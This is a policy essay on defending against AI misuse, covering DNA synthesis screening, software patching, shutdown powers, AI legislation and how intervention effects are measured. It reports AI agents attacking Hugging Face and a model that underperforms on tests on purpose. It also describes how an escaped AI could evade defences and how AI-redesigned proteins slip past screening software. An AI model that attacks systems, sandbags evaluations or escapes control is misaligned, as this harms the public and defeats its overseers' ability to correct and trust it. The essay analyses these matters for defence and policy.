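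Developers also need to secure a model before they decide whether to release it, because it is worth stealing as soon as its training has gone well. If OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra, a thief could still use them. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so withholding a model may gain little time against China or Russia. It can still gain months against an amateur or a small terrorist group, who would find it very hard to steal the weights and would have to wait for someone to publish a model as good.

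## Defences outside the AI companies

A developer cannot control how people use their own copies of a capable model, but anyone who wants to cause harm with one still has to act in the physical world or on other people's computers. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain genetic material, and someone who wants to black out a city has to get into the power company's network. Defences at these steps, which AI developers do not control, work the same way whether the attacker used a closed model, a stolen copy, an open-weight model with its refusals removed or no AI at all.

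Some models will have no safeguards. In 2025, only 3% of biological design tools (AI models that design proteins or genetic sequences) had any safety measures, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. One review judged 13 of these tools risky enough to need immediate action, and eight of them were open-source.

### From a design to an outbreak

An engineered outbreak requires someone to choose or design a pathogen, obtain its genetic material or a live sample, produce it in a laboratory and release it. The pathogen then has to spread from person to person. AI developers can make the design harder and withhold advice about the rest, but suppliers, laboratories and health services control most of the later steps.

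Slowing the spread is the most general defence, because it also works against natural diseases. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If masks and cleaner air halve that to 1.5, the tenth round has only 58. Vaccines can do more but take longer. Even the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage, as IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) points out. (IFP is the Institute for Progress.)

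The guide therefore recommends gaining time at an earlier step, the purchase of synthetic DNA. Laboratories order this DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. In 2002, microbiologists rebuilt the poliovirus genome from scratch for $300,000, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000. The guide reports a comparison, made with research partners, of more than 200 other intervention points, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and none was as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and relatively few companies can make long pieces of it. A DNA order also reveals far more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes does.

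Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA screening, wrote the guide, so they might be expected to favour this step. But they concede that live pathogens are a comparably important chokepoint, since someone who has a pathogen can modify it without building a genome.

### How companies screen DNA orders

When a company receives an order for synthetic DNA, its software compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The company also checks who the customer is, for example by looking at their employer, publications and any sanctions against them. If something looks wrong, staff ask for an explanation and then fill, delay or refuse the order. They may also report the order to the police.

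Comparing DNA sequences is cheap, and free tools exist. Checking customers used to be the expensive part, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer without reducing accuracy. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210. Even so, a company that screens pays the whole cost of a benefit that everyone shares. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a company can easily decide that the checks are not worth the trouble.

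*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Some small companies may screen without announcing it. An older IFP report, *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, put roughly 80% of the industry in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen. That figure is so much higher probably because it refers to market share, and big companies are more likely to belong. For an attacker looking for a careless supplier, the number of companies that don't screen matters more than how much they sell.

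#### How much coverage is enough?

IFP's guide argues that screening DNA orders is useful even if one company doesn't do it. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. An attacker who doesn't know which DNA companies screen takes a similar risk with every order.

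Reporting suspicious orders is as important as refusing them, because a refused buyer can try another company. Suppose a buyer picks companies at random, screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and half of the refusals lead the police to the buyer. A buyer who keeps trying has a 90% chance of eventually getting the material if 20% of companies screen, a 67% chance if 55% do, and a 44% chance if 80% do. If nobody follows up refusals, the buyer eventually succeeds in all three cases.

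In a more detailed model by Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, patchy screening also achieved almost nothing, and the benefit grew quickly once coverage passed 50% to 60%. The guide's target for 2030 is for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### What the law requires in late 2026

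On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will make screening a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main rules, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
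- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test both the programs and the suppliers.

Under this policy, researchers who break the rules can immediately lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy replaced a 2024 framework that let suppliers vouch for their own compliance.

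The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding. American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). If federally funded customers buy as much on average as other American customers, the policy directly covers only about 23% to 30% of world purchases. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but nothing requires them to.

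A funding rule can also help attackers, because researchers have to be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and an attacker can use the same information to pick out the ones that aren't. A law that covers every supplier would avoid this problem, and two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could become that law. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Screening costs AI companies almost nothing, which may have made it easier for them to sign.

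Other countries are mostly further behind. Britain has voluntary guidance, and New Zealand's bill has stalled. The European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. China has about a third of the world's providers and no national policy, although its largest companies have joined the industry consortium. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes adding screening to the two governments' AI talks, since neither side would have to give up much.

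### What tests of screening have found

Tests with realistic orders suggest that screening is still weak. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes tests of companies' whole screening process, planned in 2024 and 2025, using different kinds of customers and sequences. Most results of such tests are kept secret to avoid helping attackers. IFP's guide, which was written with access to evidence from three unpublished studies, concludes that current screening would not stop a determined buyer. Its writers also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office with no questions asked. A study published in 2025 found similar problems, but experts disagreed about its methods.

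AI can make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes how researchers used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Not all the screening programs they tested could reliably detect the redesigned versions, and developers then updated the programs. In laboratory tests with harmless proteins, a few of the redesigned versions did not reliably keep their function, so evading the software is easier than making a protein that works. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a more recent model found a way past certain screening systems, though the method would be inconvenient in practice.

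Short pieces of DNA are another weakness in screening, because they contain less information, more companies sell them, and no single company sees what a customer has ordered elsewhere. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio have promoted screening for years, but in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* they now consider screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself, because assembly methods have improved. Sentinel Bio is adding work on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens, and says it would give screening a lower priority if screening stopped working well.

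The new American policy addresses some of this, but *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports doubts among biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines that laboratories already own, and that people can alter pathogens without synthesising DNA from scratch. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do its part.

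Imperfect screening can still be worth its cost. British and European analysts estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. That figure depends on how likely engineered pandemics are and how many of them screening would prevent, and neither is well known.

### Finding flaws and installing repairs

The defence for software is to repair flaws before attackers use them. Someone has to find and report each flaw, the software's maintainers have to write and test a repair, and every owner of an affected computer has to install it. Of these steps, AI appears to have most clearly sped up finding flaws. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands.

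Publishing a repair also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. This used to take skill and often weeks of work, but GLM-5.3 did it for Firefox before users had the repairs. The time owners can safely wait before updating is disappearing.

Many owners are much slower than that. Microsoft released a repair for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry attack used the same flaw on 12 May, 59 days later, and disrupted hospitals across England that had not installed the repair. Owners often have good reasons to wait, because an update can break a hospital scanner or stop a factory. Some old equipment no longer gets updates at all.

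Suppose owners repair half of the computers that still have a flaw every 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to turn the published repair into an attack, 63% of the computers are still vulnerable when they finish, compared with 98% if they need only one day. In the one-day case, the average computer stays open to attack for another 42 days. If owners repaired half of the remaining computers every five days instead, that average would fall to about six days. Faster installation would greatly reduce ordinary crime, but an attack that spreads by itself could still reach most of the computers in the first few hours. Power companies and hospitals therefore also need to isolate their most important equipment and be able to run it by hand.

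Giving defenders early access to a model reduces risk only if the flaws they find are repaired and the repairs are installed. Suppose defenders find 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers can repair ten a week. After six months, maintainers will have repaired 260. If owners have installed those repairs on 60% of computers, about 16% of the openings for attackers will be gone. Finding another 1,000 flaws would not help, and it would lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal. Doubling the number of repairs per week would double the benefit. AI can help write repairs too, but someone still has to check that they don't break anything, and much important software depends on a few volunteers.

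### Preparing before dangerous abilities spread

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model and spreads later through open-weight models, theft and cheaper hardware. Many people argue that society should use the time in between to prepare. They don't expect governments to keep the ability rare forever, so they want to make it less harmful by the time it is common. On this view, controls on chips and model releases are useful mainly because they give society more time to prepare.

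The Institute for Progress lists resilience as one of seven areas in its AI policy recommendations. Fist and colleagues define the aim as speeding up the development of technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. They want measures that do little to slow the use of existing AI, don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and don't create a regulator that could easily be misused. Vaccines and software repairs also pass the group's main test, that a measure should be useful even if the danger never appears, because diseases and criminals exist anyway. DNA screening does fairly well on these criteria, though Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could favour big suppliers, which can more easily afford to comply.

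The institute's DNA guide recommends specific projects to further this aim: a shared credential so that researchers only have to prove their identity once, a common standard for dangerous sequences, independent auditors, and built-in screening for benchtop machines. By the guide's count, fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on DNA synthesis security, and none work full-time on benchtop machines. This suggests that some easy improvements have not yet been made.

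#### Is the interval long enough?

Open-weight models have recently been only a few months behind closed ones, and institutions take longer than that to put defences in place. President Trump ordered a new DNA screening policy in May 2025. His officials issued it 15 months after the deadline, and it takes full effect 29 months after the order. Suppose another defence also took 29 months, and work on it began only when the first dangerous model appeared. If an open-weight equivalent followed six months later, the public would be exposed to it for 23 months before the defence was ready. Delaying the open-weight model by another six months would cut that to 17 months, and also starting work on the defence a year earlier would cut it to five.

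The objection is therefore a good reason to start before a dangerous model exists. A few months is long enough to install existing repairs, or for a DNA company to adopt a free screening program, but not to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide, or to replace a power grid's control systems. There may be no interval at all if someone steals the first model or its developer does not recognise what it can do.

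The case for preparing for biological attacks also rests on uncertain evidence. A trial with mid-2025 models found that they did not substantially help novices complete the full set of laboratory tasks. If the difficulty of getting materials and practical skill delays attackers for longer than expected, there will be more time to prepare. The preparations would still help against natural outbreaks.

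#### Would these defences stop an AI that has escaped?

Outside defences are designed mainly to stop people with limited skill, money and patience. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control might have far more of all three. It could search for new software flaws faster than people could fix the known ones, and it could pay a trusted scientist to order the materials it needed, or trick one into doing so. It might even help to run the defences, if companies used copies of the same model to check orders or write software fixes.

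That is a serious limit, but an escaped system would need computers, money and probably human helpers, at least at first. Repaired software and identity checks make all of these harder to get. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for instance, Hugging Face's own security mattered as well as OpenAI's. Such defences could stop an early escape by a system only somewhat better than human hackers, or slow it enough for someone to notice and order a shutdown.

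These measures would probably gain little time against a system much more capable than the people and programs defending against it. People who expect such a system soon have reason to put more effort into training, internal testing and the pace of research, where they can still affect whether anyone builds it. Defences against misuse also do little to stop officials or executives from using an obedient model to seize power, since they may control the agencies that screen orders and protect networks.

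## Who can act, and whether they can act in time

A test or a shutdown switch prevents harm only if someone uses it before the harm happens. That person or institution needs the authority to act, enough information to know they must, and a reason to act despite the drawbacks. In July 2026 OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it was running them. But the attack ended on 13 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A government with the power to order a shutdown would not have stopped the attack either, because it had even less information than OpenAI.

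METR's evaluators had plenty of information during their eleven weeks at Anthropic but no power to stop anything. A company may have both and still carry on, because it expects a rival to overtake it if it stops.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why it is hard to act in time in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission that thought the worst effect of cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

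California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has faced both halves of the dilemma. In 2024 he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to have outside safety audits and a "kill switch", according to San Jose Inside's *Newsom Changes Mind on AI, Orders CA Agencies to Develop Safety Plans*. He worried that the bill would stifle innovation and objected that smaller models, which it exempted, could also be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026). Advisers he appointed after the veto warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that the chance to set effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely", as quoted in TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked several organisations, he asked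 a new panel to consider a kill switch. Waiting gave him better evidence and more public support, but it took two years.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and to look hard for early signs of error. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules that come too soon may entrench bad policy, while delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, is partly an attempt to find early signs of error. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks what they claim. This is a sensible way to learn, but SB 53 gives California no power to halt a dangerous model, so officials who learned of one could do little about it directly.

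### Rules that wait for a threshold

A threshold rule is another answer to the dilemma. Legislators decide now what a developer must do once a model passes a specified threshold, and the requirements don't apply until then. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept such a rule, because on that view it will impose almost no burden for years.

The line has to come well before the danger, because it takes time to notice that a model has crossed it and more time to respond. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, and a rule takes a year to become binding. After three doublings, AI would be handling tasks eight times as long as those the rule's drafters had in mind. If models can do about a working week's work today, they would be able to do eight weeks' work by then. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor is about ten. A year is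 not an unusual delay. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but if danger grew in proportion to it, the same arithmetic would show where to put the line. If it takes up to four months to notice that a model has crossed the line and twelve to respond, task length could double four times in those sixteen months, so the line would have to be at a sixteenth of the dangerous level. A rule set that low would apply to many harmless models, and companies would fight it. If inspectors already worked inside the companies and officials could order a halt at once, two weeks might be enough, and the line could be at about 92% of the dangerous level. A government that can act quickly can therefore leave companies alone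 for longer.

A threshold rule can fail if its wording is vague. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model if that work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company could argue that no risk is imminent until a model has escaped, while an official who disliked the company could claim that any of its models poses an imminent risk. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, though companies can stay just below it.

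The rule also fails if nobody notices that a model has crossed the threshold. That could easily happen, since METR has doubts about Anthropic's early-warning line and GPT-6 Astra can do badly on tests on purpose. A threshold that applies only at release would also miss months of internal use before then.

### What the companies have promised

Developers know the most about their models and can stop them fastest, so a developer's promise could be valuable, but the developer can also change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

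Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, then announce the decision and remain more protective than the other developer.

Either policy makes sense for a single company, since a pause might hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But if every company has an exception for competition, the least cautious one can lower everybody's standards. The exceptions are also most likely to apply in a close race, when people most need the safeguards.

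In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and mostly concerns measures such as internal and external safety auditors. A company could therefore ignore it without breaking the law, though doing so might be embarrassing.

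Companies sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In the same essay he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments before training and internal use, let the government block unsafe models, and possibly impose a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but said Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that the only federal bill it had supported did none of these things.

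Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. The draft would require testing, safety plans, incident reports and regular outside reviews, but it would override some state laws and allow the government to block a model only in narrow circumstances. Amodei says he will make the stronger proposals one of his priorities. Bullock suggests an easy test of this, in which someone writes the bill the essay describes and asks Anthropic whether it supports it.

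### What state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to a summary by the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The developer must also give the state summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. A company therefore has a legal reason to keep the promises in its framework, although it writes most of them itself.

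Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). But few incidents count as critical. San Jose Inside reports that the law covers only those that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", though the statute also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. Most of the hacking incidents of 2026 would probably not qualify, because nobody died or was hurt.

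California's November report recommends that companies report more kinds of incident and do so within 48 hours. OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents on 20 July. A 15-day limit would have let it wait until 4 August to report, while a 48-hour limit would have required a report by 22 July, giving other companies running similar tests 13 more days to check their own systems. Adding such attacks to the incidents companies must report matters more, because no deadline applies to an incident that a company doesn't have to report. Neither change would have shortened the week OpenAI needed to find out what had happened.

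New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring an independent audit every year, but only from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower and mainly covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam.

The most prominent attempt at enforcement is a lawsuit. In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports. If he wins, every developer will have a stronger financial reason to contain its agents. But a court case comes after the harm and may take years, so it can't stop an attack in progress.

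The recommendations in the November report, which the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts, would give California much stronger powers. The state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would have to show that they could shut down their models. California could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Length News. Developers would have to disclose how much computing capacity they use to automate AI development, which would give officials some of the information they need to decide on a cap. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be the first outsiders to know that something is wrong.

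None of this is binding until legislators act. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly to put incident reporting and shutdown powers into law. An ordinary California law passed in autumn 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make an urgent law effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house. California has unusual reach for a state because many of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

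### What Congress could pass

Congress could bind developers in every state, but it has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to Trahan's office, it would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

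Trahan has since been revising the bill. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and it would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, so they may make the bill harder to pass as well as more useful.

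Three other representatives, one of them a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stricter rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors are still drafting the bill. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead model testing.

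Some members of Congress want to go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring also mentions a planned bill from Representative Ro Khanna that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. AI company employees who disabled technical safeguards could face criminal penalties.

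Passing a bill would be difficult even after the Democrats' large victory in November. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, assuming everyone votes. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in the new Congress. Even if they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

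Trump would likely veto any strong bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, points out that Congress can still do a good deal. It can pass measures popular enough to survive a veto, perhaps including whistleblower protections and a duty to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights. It can add funding for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to a defence or spending bill that the president would find hard to refuse. The Senate can reject unsuitable nominees for government AI posts. Either house can also make company staff answer questions under oath about which models they are training and whether they have withheld embarrassing test results. Such hearings cannot stop a model, but they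 provide information and don't require the president's signature.

### Who could order a shutdown

Several of these proposals include a power to stop a dangerous model. They differ in who would use it and how bad things would have to be first.

| Proposal | Who could act | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| California's November report | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control |
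| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk from developing, releasing or internally using a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | The system has caused certain catastrophic incidents |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model |

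The AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown order would come too late to prevent the first catastrophe, though it could limit the damage. The Act would also require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, which they could use before an order came.

California's officials could issue an order that took effect immediately, before a court had ruled, and the developer could then ask a judge to suspend it. According to UA.News, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could keep running until a judge decided.

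In an emergency, California's approach is better because officials can shut a model down first and have a court review the decision afterward. A mistaken shutdown may disrupt many businesses, but officials can reverse it the next day, and they may not be able to reverse a model's escape. The argument for going to a judge first is that a government could use shutdowns to punish its opponents or take control of an industry. Quick court review and a published explanation would provide some protection against that without leaving a dangerous model running.

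All four proposals are designed mainly for a late stage. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This would be especially useful for problems such as poor protection of model weights, which may exist for months before anyone exploits them.

### The European Union and talks with China

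The European Union already has some of the powers that American legislators are discussing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

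A developer that wants European customers therefore has a strong incentive to comply. The Commission has less influence over a model that an American company uses only internally, where loss of control might begin. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to know whether it would withdraw a popular American model if the US government objected.

The US and China could together bind nearly all the leading developers, but they have agreed only to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. Neither measure limits what a company may build. The channel could still save time in an emergency, for instance if one country needed the other to shut down computers running an escaped model. A limit on training would be much harder to arrange, because each government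 would need a way to check that the other was complying.

### Can legislation still come in time?

In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about how slowly politics moves, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". The elections then gave Democrats control of Congress, and METR published evidence that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Over the following weeks, people who agreed that laws were necessary disagreed about whether they could still come in time.

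Wiblin thinks companies may be able to fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, and that they need to slow down while their models are around human level. He doesn't believe two-thirds of Congress would vote for rules strong enough to make them do so. He guesses that getting those votes would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. Until then, he wants California to act as a stopgap.

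He also wants people to write good legislation before that event happens. Afterwards, many more legislators would be involved, most of whom would know little about AI, and an angry public might welcome any measure that hurt the companies. Both carefully written bills and bad ones would then be much more likely to pass than they are now.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and the states were putting pressure on Congress. She saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". A September poll gives her view some support: 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

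A third group wants a pause in AI development to give Congress the time it lacks. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, argues that a pause would let Congress write high-quality laws. But a compulsory pause would itself require a law or an order from a president who opposes a pause.

Purser could be right about Congress and the law could still come too late. Suppose Congress passes a bill in July 2027 and it takes a year to become binding. By then, 18 months after the new Congress began, the length of tasks that models can handle would have doubled four and a half times, making it about 23 times longer. The AI Futures Project expects AI to fully automate coding between 2027 and 2030. The law would be in time only if that happens after July 2028.

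Relying on a shock is also risky, because the next serious failure might be the theft of a model, which the public may never hear about, or the catastrophe itself. Congress can reduce both problems by making the simplest duties binding as soon as a bill becomes law. Companies could start reporting incidents and disclosing their largest training runs within days, and officials could use those reports over the following year while they license auditors and write detailed standards.

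## How the effect of an intervention is measured

A law can take effect in time and still make no difference, and it would be hard to tell. Doctors can test a vaccine by comparing how many people fall ill with and without it, but nobody can compare numbers of AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, pointed out that the worry is mostly about future systems, so there are no examples to study, past incidents or statistics on how often they occur. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the result in biology, where well-informed people still can't agree on how worried to be.

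Waiting for evidence would not help much either. Suppose an intervention cuts the probability of catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would rise from about 90% to 95%, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the intervention works.

### With and without, not before and after

The effect of an intervention is the probability of catastrophe with it minus the probability over the same period without it, which is called the counterfactual probability. If a law lowers the probability of catastrophe over the next year from 2% to 1.5%, its effect is −0.5 percentage points.

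People often measure a law's effect by comparing the risk before and after it, which can give the wrong answer when models are improving. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% this year and would rise to 2% next year, but a new law holds it to 1.5%. The law appears to have raised the risk by half a percentage point, even though next year's risk would have been 2% without it.

The counterfactual also includes whatever people would have done anyway. A law that requires a safety test adds very little if a company already runs a good one, but it adds a lot if the company was about to drop the test to keep up with a competitor.

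Nobody can observe the same year both with and without a law, so researchers estimate parts of the law's effect and combine them. For example, the earlier estimates for export controls and compute cuts are counterfactual, but they are given in months of delay. Someone still has to judge how much each month lowers the probability of catastrophe.

### Experiments on one step

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who receives an intervention, so the groups with and without it are alike on average. The group without it shows how the other group would have fared without the intervention. Such experiments are quick when the subjects are AI models. When AISI ran its hacking exercise about 500 times with clearer instructions, the attacks nearly disappeared. Experiments on people take much longer, and for a long time there were few good ones. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024)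 found that existing studies were often speculative or weak in their methods.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

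Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three of the tasks that formed the core of the process, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Newspaper readers told that AI made "no significant difference" could easily have concluded that it had no effect.

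Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. But people with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

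#### From one step to the whole risk

For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimated that novices with AI did 1.32 times as well as those without it, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Suppose novices account for a fifth of the risk of an engineered outbreak, and their chance of carrying out an attack changes in the same proportion. Giving them all AI would then raise the total risk by about 6%, with a range from a 6% fall to a 27% rise. Keeping AI from them would prevent that change.

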